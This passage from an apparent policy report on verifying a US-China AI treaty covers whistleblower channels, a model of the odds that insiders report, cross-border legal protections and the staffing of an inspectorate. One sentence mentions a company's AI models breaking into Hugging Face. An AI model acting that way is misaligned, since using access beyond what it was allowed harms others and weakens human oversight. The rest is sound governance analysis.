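| Who can report? | Mainly employees of AI developers and their suppliers | Anyone with relevant information, including contractors and officials |
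| Who receives reports? | The verifier, preferably in person | The inspectorate or any party to the treaty |
| How is the person's identity protected? | Many employees make regular visits, so nobody stands out | Confidential channels, anonymous if the person wishes |
| How are secrets protected? | Agreed limits on what staff may disclose | A general duty on the inspectorate to protect them |
| Are there rewards? | Possibly, for confirmed reports | "Incentives", with no details |

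The reference agreement needs a narrower list of reportable breaches than Article X has. An engineer who thinks that all advanced AI could cause extinction could use Article X to report a declared, lawful training run. The list should cover undeclared runs and clusters, false declarations, and attempts to hide evidence from inspectors. It should include plans as well as completed acts, because a report before a run starts leaves the most time to respond. People with other safety concerns could take them to domestic regulators or their companies' internal evaluators.

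Nearly everyone with useful knowledge should be able to report, including electricians, guards, customs officers and former employees. Protection should depend on whether they honestly believed what they reported, since few of them could prove a violation alone. An engineer, for example, might know only that managers had told the night shift to record a training job as customer service.

Many employees would not know that they were working on something illegal. Melman noted that workers in American industry often made parts without knowing what they were for. Similarly, a technician who installs servers cannot tell whether the building has been declared. The treaty could require every declared data center to display a certificate with a code number at its entrance, and the inspectorate could publish a list of valid codes without giving the addresses. Builders and repair crews at an undeclared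 site would then see no certificate, or one with a code that they could check and find was not on the list. Employees at declared sites could spot false entries when they check their company's declarations in the guarded room used for interviews.

Reports should go straight to the inspectorate, because employers may ignore them, as the FBI did when Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound forensic tests (Grimes, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016)). Article X also lets people report to any party to the treaty. Under the reference agreement, that would allow an American engineer to take secrets to the Chinese government, which the US government would probably call espionage whatever the treaty said. Both governments would find a jointly run office easier to accept.

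An employee also has to reach that office without being noticed. Encryption protects messages in transit, but it is of little use if a camera can see the screen or the employer has tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues would therefore rather have employees report in person, in the same kind of secured building they suggest for interviews. The company would regularly send its relevant employees there, and every visit would last the same amount of time whether or not the person had anything to report. Two 20-minute visits a year for 1,000 employees would take about 670 hours, which even a small office could manage.

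Visits every six months would be too infrequent for some violations. A forbidden run on 50,000 H100s takes 58 days, so an employee would have only about a 32 percent chance of a scheduled visit during the run. Staff at the largest sites could visit monthly, and everyone should have an emergency channel. Regular visits are also impractical for suppliers such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous internet connections for people the government is not watching closely.

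To protect trade secrets, the parties could agree in advance what a reporter may reveal. The location of a cluster, the number of chips and the dates of a run would be enough to start an investigation. Baker and colleagues would not let employees bring digital copies of models, data or code. This rule also saves the inspectorate from having to explain why it holds a company's most valuable files.

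### From a report to a finding

A channel open to everyone will receive many reports that are false, trivial or impossible to understand. According to Portnoy, the European Commission of Human Rights had received about 4,600 complaints from individuals since 1953 and rejected around 95 percent without asking the accused government for comment. An AI inspectorate that received 400 reports a year and screened out the same share would have 20 left to investigate. But the Commission could reject many complaints on legal grounds, while an inspectorate may need a satellite image before it can dismiss a tip about a warehouse.

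Under Portnoy's proposal for arms control, a rival government would first compare each report of a violation with its own intelligence, then question the accused government if the concern seemed serious, and finally seek an inspection or sanctions. The first step would be dangerous for a laboratory employee, because the details of a report may identify them. The inspectorate should check reports itself, using the chip balance, electricity records and satellite images. If it needed help from a national intelligence agency, it could ask about a site without revealing that anyone had reported it.

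The inspectorate also has to decide how to treat anonymous reports. Rotblat would disregard them and investigate the background of everyone who made a report. That would deter hoaxes, but also engineers who fear being identified. An anonymous report can still contain facts that are easy to check, such as the coordinates of a building or the serial numbers of its chips. The inspectorate could treat such reports as leads, as it would secret intelligence, and require independent evidence before finding a breach.

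Planted reports would be harder to detect than hoaxes because their authors could include true details. A violator might use them to send inspectors to innocent factories, either to embarrass the inspectors or to use up the year's challenge inspections. A rival's intelligence agency might pay an employee to repeat something it had learned by spying, so that one source looked like two. A government could also set up a fake reporting office to find out which of its engineers were willing to talk. Publishing the real office's address would help employees avoid fake ones. To guard against planted reports, the inspectorate should ask how each person learned what they reported, and be wary of a sudden group of very similar reports.

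An employee who reports a violation should hear what happened to the report, or they may conclude that nobody read it and go to a newspaper. At the first meeting, the inspectorate could give the employee a code to use on later visits. On those visits, it could say whether the case is still open and ask further questions. It should not reveal what else it knows, in case the employee is working for the government under suspicion.

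### Whether to pay for reports

In 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million, worth more than $10 million today. The accused government would pay it and get the money back if the report was wrong. Rotblat thought people should report out of moral duty and worried that money would encourage false accusations. Baker and colleagues would reduce that risk by paying only for independently confirmed reports.

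The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known whistleblower program. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that their information helps to impose. According to Baker and colleagues, these rewards came to about $600 million in 2023, which implies at least $2 billion in fines. The reference agreement imposes no fines, so the parties would have to pay rewards from a fund set up in advance.

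Money would probably influence guards and technicians more than senior researchers, who may already be rich. Rewards would also be hard to deliver. Portnoy could not see how an informant under a hostile government would collect one, and a large payment would give the person away. The fund could hold the money abroad until the person could claim it, but that would not help someone who can never leave the country much. Rewards for confirmed reports seem worth offering, provided that the system does not depend on them working. Legal protection and asylum may matter more to someone deciding whether to speak.

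### The chance that someone reports

Suppose that *N* people know enough to report a violation, that each has a probability *p* of doing so in any year, and that the secret has to last *t* years. The expected number of reports is *Npt*. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − e^(−*Npt*)

If 1,000 insiders each have a probability *p* of 0.001 of reporting a violation in a given year, the expected number of reports over two years is two, and the chance of at least one is 86 percent. If *p* is 0.000004, that chance is less than 1 percent. The chance of a report therefore depends almost entirely on *p*, which nobody has measured for people who work on AI.

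The lower figure comes from Grimes, who wanted to show that large conspiracies are hard to keep secret. He took three secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each one came out, and calculated *p* from that.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
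| The Tuskegee study, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes deliberately overcounted the people who knew, to get the lowest plausible value of *p*, and for the NSA he used its entire staff. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the number who knew might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If only 300 people knew, *p* would be about 0.00039, and the chance of a report from 1,000 AI insiders over two years would rise from under 1 percent to 54 percent.

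Another error pushes the estimate of *p* in the opposite direction, because Grimes's three cases are all secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets people have kept, so nobody knows what share of all secrets come out. If most secrets last, Grimes's cases will make people look more likely to talk than they are. Because one error makes *p* too low and the other makes it too high, the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

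Grimes's formula also mistakenly treats the probability of a leak in a given year as the expected number of leaks, so it can never predict more than one leak a year on average. For 1,000 insiders, two years and a *p* of 0.001, it puts the chance of a leak at 72 percent instead of 86. The difference is negligible at his lowest value of *p*.

All three of Grimes's cases are American. The Soviet biological weapons program gives a rough comparison. If 30,000 people kept that program secret for 14 years, his method gives a *p* of about 0.0000017. Like the NSA figure, this estimate is probably too low for the people who understood the whole program, because many staff may have believed they were making vaccines. Still, it suggests that a determined state can keep the overall rate very low.

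Hagen adds that a conspiracy needs to stay secret only until it succeeds. The next table applies this to AI by comparing two years with a 58-day forbidden run, and also shows a team of 20.

| *p* per year | 1,000 insiders, two years | 1,000 insiders, 58 days | 20 insiders, two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 | 0.8% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 0.000245 | 39% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 86% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 80% | 33% |

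A good reporting channel might raise *p*. In the model, raising *p* tenfold has the same effect as having ten times as many insiders, and an inspectorate cannot influence how many people a violator employs. A channel can also make a report more likely to lead to action. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until a whistleblower drew public attention to it in 1972.

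### Public dissent at AI companies

Employees of AI companies have been willing to criticize their employers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about the risks of AI, and six withheld their names. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter opposing the use of their companies' models for mass domestic surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The same month, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned and published a letter warning that the world was in peril.

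These examples are a poor basis for estimating *p*. The people who spoke out risked their jobs and friendships, and many had already left or acted alongside hundreds of colleagues. An engineer who reported a secret government training run might have to act alone and face a long prison sentence. The letters also provide very little evidence about employees in China. At most, they suggest that some American AI staff would use a safe channel to report wrongdoing by a company. A government project would probably recruit people who had never signed such a letter.

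### Loyalty, small teams and automation

In the model, people decide independently, but members of a secret project share the same managers, fears and beliefs. Portnoy expected that people caught between a treaty and their own government would usually do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. If everyone in a laboratory thinks the other side is already cheating, *p* may be tiny for all of them.

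Suppose each employee's annual chance of reporting a violation, *p*, is the same across the workforce and equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.000004. The chance of at least one report over two years is then 44 percent with 1,000 employees and only 54 percent with 10,000, because a loyal workforce would probably stay quiet even if it were large. Governments could make reporting seem less disloyal by publicly telling their engineers that it is legitimate. This would also make it more awkward for a government to ask those engineers to keep a violation secret.

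A violator can also reduce *N* by using a small team and telling each person as little as possible. The table shows how much this reduces reporting. The people most likely to notice such a team may be its suppliers and construction workers. They know less than the researchers, but they are harder to select for loyalty, and they could easily check whether the site has the certificate that a declared site would have.

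AI could shrink these teams further. If it reduced the number of insiders from 1,000 to 100, the chance of a report over two years would fall from 86 percent to 18 percent at a *p* of 0.001. Even if AI systems do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including the project's leaders and the workers who build and maintain data centers.

AI systems that do engineering work could also be trained to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could remove this behavior, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it themselves. There might be only a few such people, all chosen by the violator. An AI system could also misunderstand a lawful project and report it, so its reports would need the same checks as anyone else's.

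## Protecting whistleblowers across borders

A secure reporting office is of little use to engineers who expect to lose their jobs or go to prison for contacting it. California and the European Union protect some AI employees who report to a regulator, but neither names an arms control inspectorate among the bodies employees may report to.

Suppose an engineer named Lin works for an AI company in San Francisco. She is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa, and her parents live in Shanghai. The reference agreement is in force, and Congress has outlawed the runs the agreement forbids but has added no protection for people who report them. Lin learns that her employer is doing one of these runs. She wants to tell the inspectorate where the chips are, how many there are and when the run began.

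### Her contract and her job

Lin has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Even if a court would refuse to enforce such an agreement, few employees want to risk their own money to find out.

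California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids developers to silence or punish certain employees who report dangers. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits this protection to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the act, or a danger that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem.

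SB 53 would probably not help Lin. She trains models and has no safety role, and the act doesn't require developers to announce a run. She would do better under California's older whistleblower law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the older law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government or law enforcement agency. Lin could therefore report the run to the attorney general, but a court might not count an international inspectorate as a government agency.

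Neither law clearly covers contractors. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large. Employees can also sue. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Without such a rule, retaliation is very hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the two events were unrelated, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true.

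A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any breach of federal law connected with AI, a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger", or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI. Workers who faced retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay and damages, and no contract could waive these rights. Whistleblowers could report to a supervisor, to Congress, to the attorney general or to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". The bill doesn't specify whether that phrase includes foreign or international agencies.

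Sayidali and colleagues value the bill mainly because many serious AI risks aren't illegal yet. They doubt that current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Lin's position is simpler under the reference agreement, because she only has to believe that someone broke a specific rule.

The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defense bill's future as uncertain in mid-November. Both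 bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January, and supporters of the protections would then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

California's protections could change too. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

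### Trade secrets and her visa

Lin's report might include trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't cover disclosures to an international inspectorate, so Lin's employer could sue her if she went there directly. Prosecutors might also consider charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which carries up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. They would have to prove that she meant to help China or knew that she would. They would probably investigate this, because China helps run the inspectorate and Lin is a Chinese citizen.

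A whistleblower on an employer-sponsored visa who loses her job normally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the United States. Under the Senate bill, she would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court only if it had not decided her case after 180 days. She might therefore have to leave the country four months before she could sue.

Her safest choice today would be to tell an American agency and hope that it informs the inspectorate. That is reasonable if the company has deceived the government but useless if the government ordered the run.

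### If she worked in Europe or China

If Lin worked in Paris under a French contract, the EU Whistleblower Directive would protect her. According to Koivula and Koch, it covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, and it explicitly applies to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. They can report inside the company or to national authorities, and in some urgent cases to the public. The directive also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, and people who reveal trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose a breach.

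The EU Whistleblower Directive is a useful precedent because it gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities. A French engineer can bypass her own government and report to an institution that her government has agreed to accept. But the inspectorate is not an EU body, and the directive doesn't override national rules on classified information.

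Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through its online tool (the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Lin could report a run there if her employer planned to offer the model in Europe and had missed the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. The office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), but a large cluster could finish a forbidden run in that time.

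People outside the EU can also use the tool. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by AIWI, a whistleblower support group that advised on the tool, warns that they get European protection against retaliation only if EU law governs their contract. Lin could reach a foreign regulator from San Francisco that wanted her information but couldn't protect her job. AIWI thinks US securities law might protect some Americans instead, if their company had misled its shareholders.

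In Hangzhou, she would be in much more danger. China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report threats to network security to the Chinese authorities, who must keep the person's identity confidential. China's rules on generative AI let users report services that break the law. Neither allows reports to a foreign body. Under the Criminal Law, unlawfully giving state secrets or intelligence to an organization outside the country normally carries five to ten years in prison. The sentence can be life, or death if the harm to the state is especially grave. Since 2021, unlawfully giving trade secrets to foreign organizations has been a separate crime. People whose work involves state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and the restriction can continue after they leave the job.

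| Law or tool in late 2026 | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Does the inspectorate count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees with safety responsibilities | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, the company | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, the company | Unclear |
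| EU Whistleblower Directive (in force) | Workers, suppliers, applicants and former staff | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | The company, national authorities, EU bodies, sometimes the public | No |
| AI Office tool (in use) | People professionally connected to a provider | Breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office | No |
| Chinese reporting rules (in force) | Anyone, or users of a service | Network threats and unlawful AI services | Chinese authorities | No, and reporting to it could be a crime |

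### What the treaty would have to add

The parties would first have to promise to let people report to the inspectorate. Other treaties contain similar promises. Under the Maritime Labour Convention, sailors can complain to officials in a foreign port about conditions on their ship, and governments must punish anyone who retaliates against them. China has ratified that convention, but the United States has not. An optional protocol to the UN Convention against Torture forbids officials to punish anyone for giving information to its international inspectors, "whether true or false". Neither China nor the United States has joined the protocol.

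A promise in the treaty might not protect Lin in an American court. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation isn't automatically enforceable as domestic law. Congress would have to add the inspectorate to the lists of permitted recipients in the laws on trade secrets and retaliation. China would need an exception in its criminal law.

The immunity should be narrow enough for defense ministries to accept. It could read: "A person who reasonably believes that a party has breached this agreement may tell the inspectorate the location of a data center, the number and type of its chips, and the dates and size of a training run. Doing so is not a crime or a breach of contract." The immunity would not cover people who copied model weights or deliberately lied. Scher and colleagues would also void any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement where it limits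 protected reports.

Article X of the draft treaty forbids retaliation through dismissal, visa cancellation, threats, prosecution or imprisonment. It also protects the whistleblower's family members and close associates, and treats mistreatment of a whistleblower as a breach of the treaty. That gives the other party grounds to respond, but it doesn't compensate Lin. National law should therefore let her sue, put the burden of proof on her employer as SB 53 does, and base fines on the company's revenue.

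Lin would have to give up her anonymity to use these rights, because under the Senate bill the Labor Department would notify her employer of her complaint. The inspectorate should keep a dated record of each report and release it to a court only if the person who made it asks. Without that record, Lin might have trouble proving she had reported anything before she was dismissed.

### Leaving the country

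Scher and colleagues want parties to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and secure transit. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs with asylum guarantees as highly feasible within a year. Setting up an office and its communications may be feasible in that time, but changing immigration and secrecy laws would probably take longer.

Existing refugee law protects whistleblowers poorly. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers people outside their country who fear persecution for reasons such as their political opinion, but a government can argue that it is merely prosecuting a whistleblower for breaking a general secrecy law. The treaty should instead entitle anyone who faces a serious threat because they made a protected report to residence, regardless of their political opinions.

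A whistleblower may be unable to travel even when a country is willing to take them. The United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport in June 2013, after he revealed the NSA's surveillance. He was stuck in a Moscow airport for more than a month before Russia gave him temporary asylum. Travel documents issued by the inspectorate would help only if airlines and transit countries had agreed in advance to accept them.

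If Lin reported a Chinese violation and then moved to the United States, China would call her a defector, and many of her former colleagues might agree. A third country such as Switzerland would be a better host. The United States and China have no extradition treaty with each other, but both have treaties with many other countries. These treaties often exclude political offenses such as espionage, so the government that wanted her back might accuse her of theft or fraud instead. Host countries should agree to refuse extradition for any charge based on a protected report.

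Relatives are harder to protect. In 2012 the Chinese legal activist Chen Guangcheng escaped from house arrest and took refuge in the US embassy in Beijing. After negotiations between the two governments, he flew to New York with his wife and children. His nephew, who had fought with officials searching the family's home after the escape, went to prison for more than three years. A treaty could offer relocation to Lin's parents but not to every cousin and friend, and a sudden application for five passports might reveal her plan.

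### When her own government is the violator

Suppose Lin has moved back to China and discovers that the undeclared run is a government project. The government violating the treaty would then control every protection that depends on Chinese police or courts. It could declare the project secret, stop her from leaving or charge her with something unrelated to her report. An immunity clause wouldn't prevent any of this, though it would make it harder for China to claim that it was only enforcing its laws.

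An American working on a secret Pentagon training run would have more independent courts but not much more legal protection. SB 53 excludes dangers from lawful federal activity, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The Senate bill protects only a "lawful act", and giving classified information to an outside body is generally unlawful. The courts have not accepted a public-interest defense under the Espionage Act of 1917, the main law used against leakers. A 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, but it doesn't allow employees to take such information to an international body. The law implementing the treaty could allow this for the few facts on the treaty's list.

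An international body may receive reports that it isn't equipped to handle, as the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) did. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's national anti-doping agency, spent years sending WADA evidence of organized doping. WADA had no power to investigate at the time, and its staff eventually put him in touch with a German journalist. Stepanov and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, left Russia before the journalist's film appeared in December 2014. In 2016 hackers broke into her account in a WADA database that records where athletes are staying. An AI inspectorate should keep whistleblowers' addresses out of its main computer system and be ready to move people before it acts on their reports.

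Even with these precautions, the protection would be weakest for the people whose reports would matter most. Someone in Lin's position might sensibly wait until she was abroad to report, as Vanunu did, and by then the run could be over. The inspectorate should still accept late reports, since they could lead inspectors to the cluster and expose a false declaration.

### Betrayal and consent

Governments may object that these clauses pay citizens to betray their country. The usual reply is that the country itself agreed to the reporting duty. If China ratifies an agreement that lets its engineers report undeclared runs, and changes its law to match, then an official who orders a secret run breaks Chinese law, and Lin helps uphold that law by reporting the run.

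This reply is convincing only for what the state agreed to. It applies to the location of a hidden cluster but not to the design of the model or the names of Lin's colleagues. It is also weaker if a rival government pays for the report, so both parties should contribute to any reward fund. Critics can answer the argument that leaders sometimes have to break a treaty in an emergency by pointing out that a state that wants that freedom can negotiate a right to withdraw, which gives the other party warning.

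People who might rely on their government's consent also need to know about it. SB 53 requires developers to post a notice of employees' rights or send it to employees every year. Under the reference agreement, each government could sign a similar notice and have it displayed at every declared data center and AI laboratory, including military ones. Engineers who read it would know that their government had called such reports lawful. If a government refused to display the notice, the other party would know early not to count on reports from that country's engineers.

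A government might try to withdraw its consent after a violation has begun. The immunity should therefore still cover any run that started before the withdrawal took effect, and host countries should keep their promises to people who have already reported.

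## Setting up an international inspectorate

The international inspectorate, which doesn't exist yet, would receive the chip register, the results of every inspection and reports from engineers. Its founders would first have to decide who employs the inspectors.

### Mutual inspection, a new body or an old one

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who work with a treaty database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, sorted 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties by who does the inspecting. The parties can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk. They can also create a new organization, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, or delegate the work to an existing one. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, and institutions did the inspecting 4.9 percent of the time. In multilateral treaties, institutions did the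 inspecting 47.4 percent of the time.

These percentages come from small numbers. If each of the 99 mechanisms is either bilateral or multilateral, the only whole numbers that fit the percentages are 3 institutional mechanisms out of 61 and 18 out of 38. A treaty with many clauses also counts several times.

The counts show what governments have been willing to sign, but not which model catches more violations. They also leave out negotiations that failed because nobody could agree on inspectors. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institution, so the counts only weakly support the view that a multilateral AI treaty needs one. The number of inspection relationships is a better argument for an institution. Two countries that inspect each other have two relationships, one in each direction, while 20 countries that all inspect one another have 380.

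People mention the IAEA more often than any other existing body. Its statute allows it to apply safeguards to a bilateral arrangement if the parties ask, but its mandate is atomic energy. Extending that mandate to AI would probably require an amendment, which two-thirds of the agency's 180 members would have to accept. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the agency's board had still not taken effect 25 years later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues oppose giving the IAEA this extra duty. They want a new organization that deals with industry as the OPCW does and monitors continuously, as the test-ban organization does.

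Argentina and Brazil found a compromise between mutual inspection and a large institution. Since 1991 a small joint agency has checked nuclear material in both countries. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, but during a visit they answer to the joint agency. The IAEA also inspects both countries. This arrangement is probably the closest precedent for the jointly run inspectorate in the reference agreement.

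### Starting with two countries or with many

Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China and add other countries later, because an agreement is easier to change when few members have to consent. Two governments can also agree faster than 50, and most AI computing capacity is in the United States, with China a distant second. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to have enough influence to bring in almost all other countries. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an AI agreement needs an institution, but think institutions are most valuable for complicated arrangements among three or more states.

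The case for a multilateral body from the start is that chips and developers can move. A company could train its model in Malaysia, where a bilateral inspectorate would have no right of entry. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that if only the United States and China stopped advanced development, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a multilateral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation against another.

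Starting with two parties seems better, provided the treaty already sets the terms for others to join. Waiting for a global body would leave the largest clusters unchecked. Host countries such as Malaysia should be the next to join, and the warning from Scher and colleagues suggests a deadline of about two years for the rest.

Later members might not all need the same inspections. Harack and colleagues describe indirect verification, in which an international body checks whether each country's own regulator applies the agreed rules, as happens in civil aviation. This could reduce the inspectorate's work in countries with few chips. It would be much less convincing for the United States or China, where the regulator would work for the government being checked.

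### Voting with two members

On a council of two, each member has a veto, so the treaty has to specify what happens when they disagree. The table lists a suggested default for each kind of decision.

| Decision | What happens if the two governments disagree |
|---|---|
| Routine visits | They go ahead, because the director schedules them without a vote |
| Challenge inspections | They go ahead unless the panel from other countries stops them |
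| The yearly budget | Last year's budget continues, adjusted for inflation and the number of declared chips |
| A new inspection method | It starts as a six-month trial at a few sites |
| Publication of a factual report | Both governments receive it on the same day, and neither can change it |
| Choosing a new director | The deputy, from a third country, serves until they agree |

The trial rule matters because verification methods will go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical treaty's 1997 procedures still largely work, whereas AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. The OPCW has a technology center that watches for emerging threats to the treaty, and an AI inspectorate would need a similar center that can propose trials. Neither government would accept unlimited experiments, so a trial should never require access to anything the treaty protects, such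 as model weights.

The director also needs protection from the members. In 2002 the United States pressed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to remove its first director-general, José Bustani. Members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international labor tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Giving the director a single fixed term, unless both governments agreed to end it early, would make it harder for either to punish the director for an unwelcome report.

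### What existing inspectorates cost

The staff totals and the test-ban organization's budget in this table are round figures for recent years.

| | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2,500 | About 500, including some 100 inspectors | About 300 |
| Yearly budget | €442 million in 2026, including €171 million for verification | €83 million in 2026, including €33 million for verification | About $130 million |
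| Yearly inspections | More than 3,000 visits and other field activities | 210 industry inspections planned for 2026, plus visits to weapons sites | None, because its treaty is not in force |

The IAEA's budget figures come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The count of its field activities, which took place at more than 1,300 locations, comes from the agency's summary of its work in 2024. The OPCW's budget figures come from a November 2025 decision by its members. The test-ban organization mainly runs a monitoring network designed for 337 facilities.

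The OPCW's staff carried out 3,518 inspections connected with chemical weapons between 1997 and August 2025, according to a document published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Inspections are only part of the OPCW's work, which has been expensive.

The two working inspectorates, the IAEA and the OPCW, are short of money. IAEA members froze the regular budget for 2026 instead of raising it by 3.8 percent for inflation, and about €51 million of the agency's planned verification spending depends on extra contributions. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW did 241 industry inspections a year. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025) urged a return to that number, which the OPCW's members have approved for 2027. When they adopted the budget, 32 of them were behind on their payments.

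An AI inspectorate with only two main contributors would lose half its income if one stopped paying. The OPCW aims to keep €8–9 million in its working capital fund, enough for five or six weeks of spending. A reserve of a full year's budget would let the AI inspectorate operate at full strength for two years after one party stopped paying.

### A staffing estimate for the reference agreement

Nobody knows how many sites the United States and China would declare. Suppose there are 500, with about 10 million H100-equivalents between them.

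A site needs about one random visit a year for every 2,600 H100-equivalents to keep the chance of missing a forbidden run below 5 percent. At that rate, inspectors would visit three times on average in the time a run would take. The estimate assumes that each day on site requires another day for travel, preparation and writing, and that an inspector works 200 days a year.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Sites | Visits a year to each | Team and length of visit | Inspectors needed |
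|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,600 | 300 | 1 | 4 people, 3 days | 36 |
| 2,600–11,000 | 120 | 4 | 6 people, 3 days | 86 |
| 11,000–32,000 | 50 | 12 | 6 people, 4 days | 144 |
| Above 32,000 | 30 | Resident team | 2 posts, day and night | 330 |
| Total | 500 | 1,380 visits in all | | 596 |

Staffing one post around the clock takes five or six people, so the 30 largest sites need more than half of the inspectors. The visits alone would take about 26,600 inspector-days on site. In 2023, IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field worldwide, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

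The inspectorate would also need analysts. According to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), IAEA analysts compare a state's reports with inspectors' findings and other sources. Each analyst is responsible for several countries and updates their entries in a shared database, which collects news, papers and other public material twice a day. At the AI inspectorate, one analyst could cover ten sites, so 500 sites would need 50 analysts. Another 100 could search satellite images, balance the chip accounts, check training notices and handle employees' reports. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar public database for AI soon because they would not need permission. The inspectorate could then start with several years of records.

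If lawyers, translators, security staff and administrators increase the headcount by 50 percent, the total comes to about 1,120 people. At an average cost of $200,000 each, and with staff taking 74 percent of the budget as at the IAEA, the inspectorate would cost about $300 million a year, roughly the price of 10,000 H100s. An annual fee of $30 for each declared H100-equivalent would cover this, and income would grow with the number of chips to inspect.

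The estimate depends most on the number of large sites, but also on the threshold. If the parties cut the threshold by two-thirds after a year to keep up with better algorithms, a forbidden run would take a third as long at every site. The 50 sites that had monthly visits would then need resident teams instead, a net increase of about 400 inspectors. Smaller sites would also need more visits. A budget that covered only the first year's threshold would give both governments a reason not to lower it later.

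### Pay, tenure and nationality

The OPCW advertised a junior inspector's post at roughly $105,000 a year and a more senior one at roughly $126,000. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. They see this pay gap as a serious obstacle to recruitment.

High AI salaries are a smaller obstacle if most inspectors don't need AI expertise. Good technicians can count servers, read meters and watch a gate. Perhaps 40 specialists would have to judge whether a job log records training a model or serving customers. Paying them $700,000 each would cost $28 million, less than a tenth of the budget, though colleagues on the same team would resent it. Borrowing engineers from AI companies would be cheaper, but they would be inspecting their employers or their employers' rivals.

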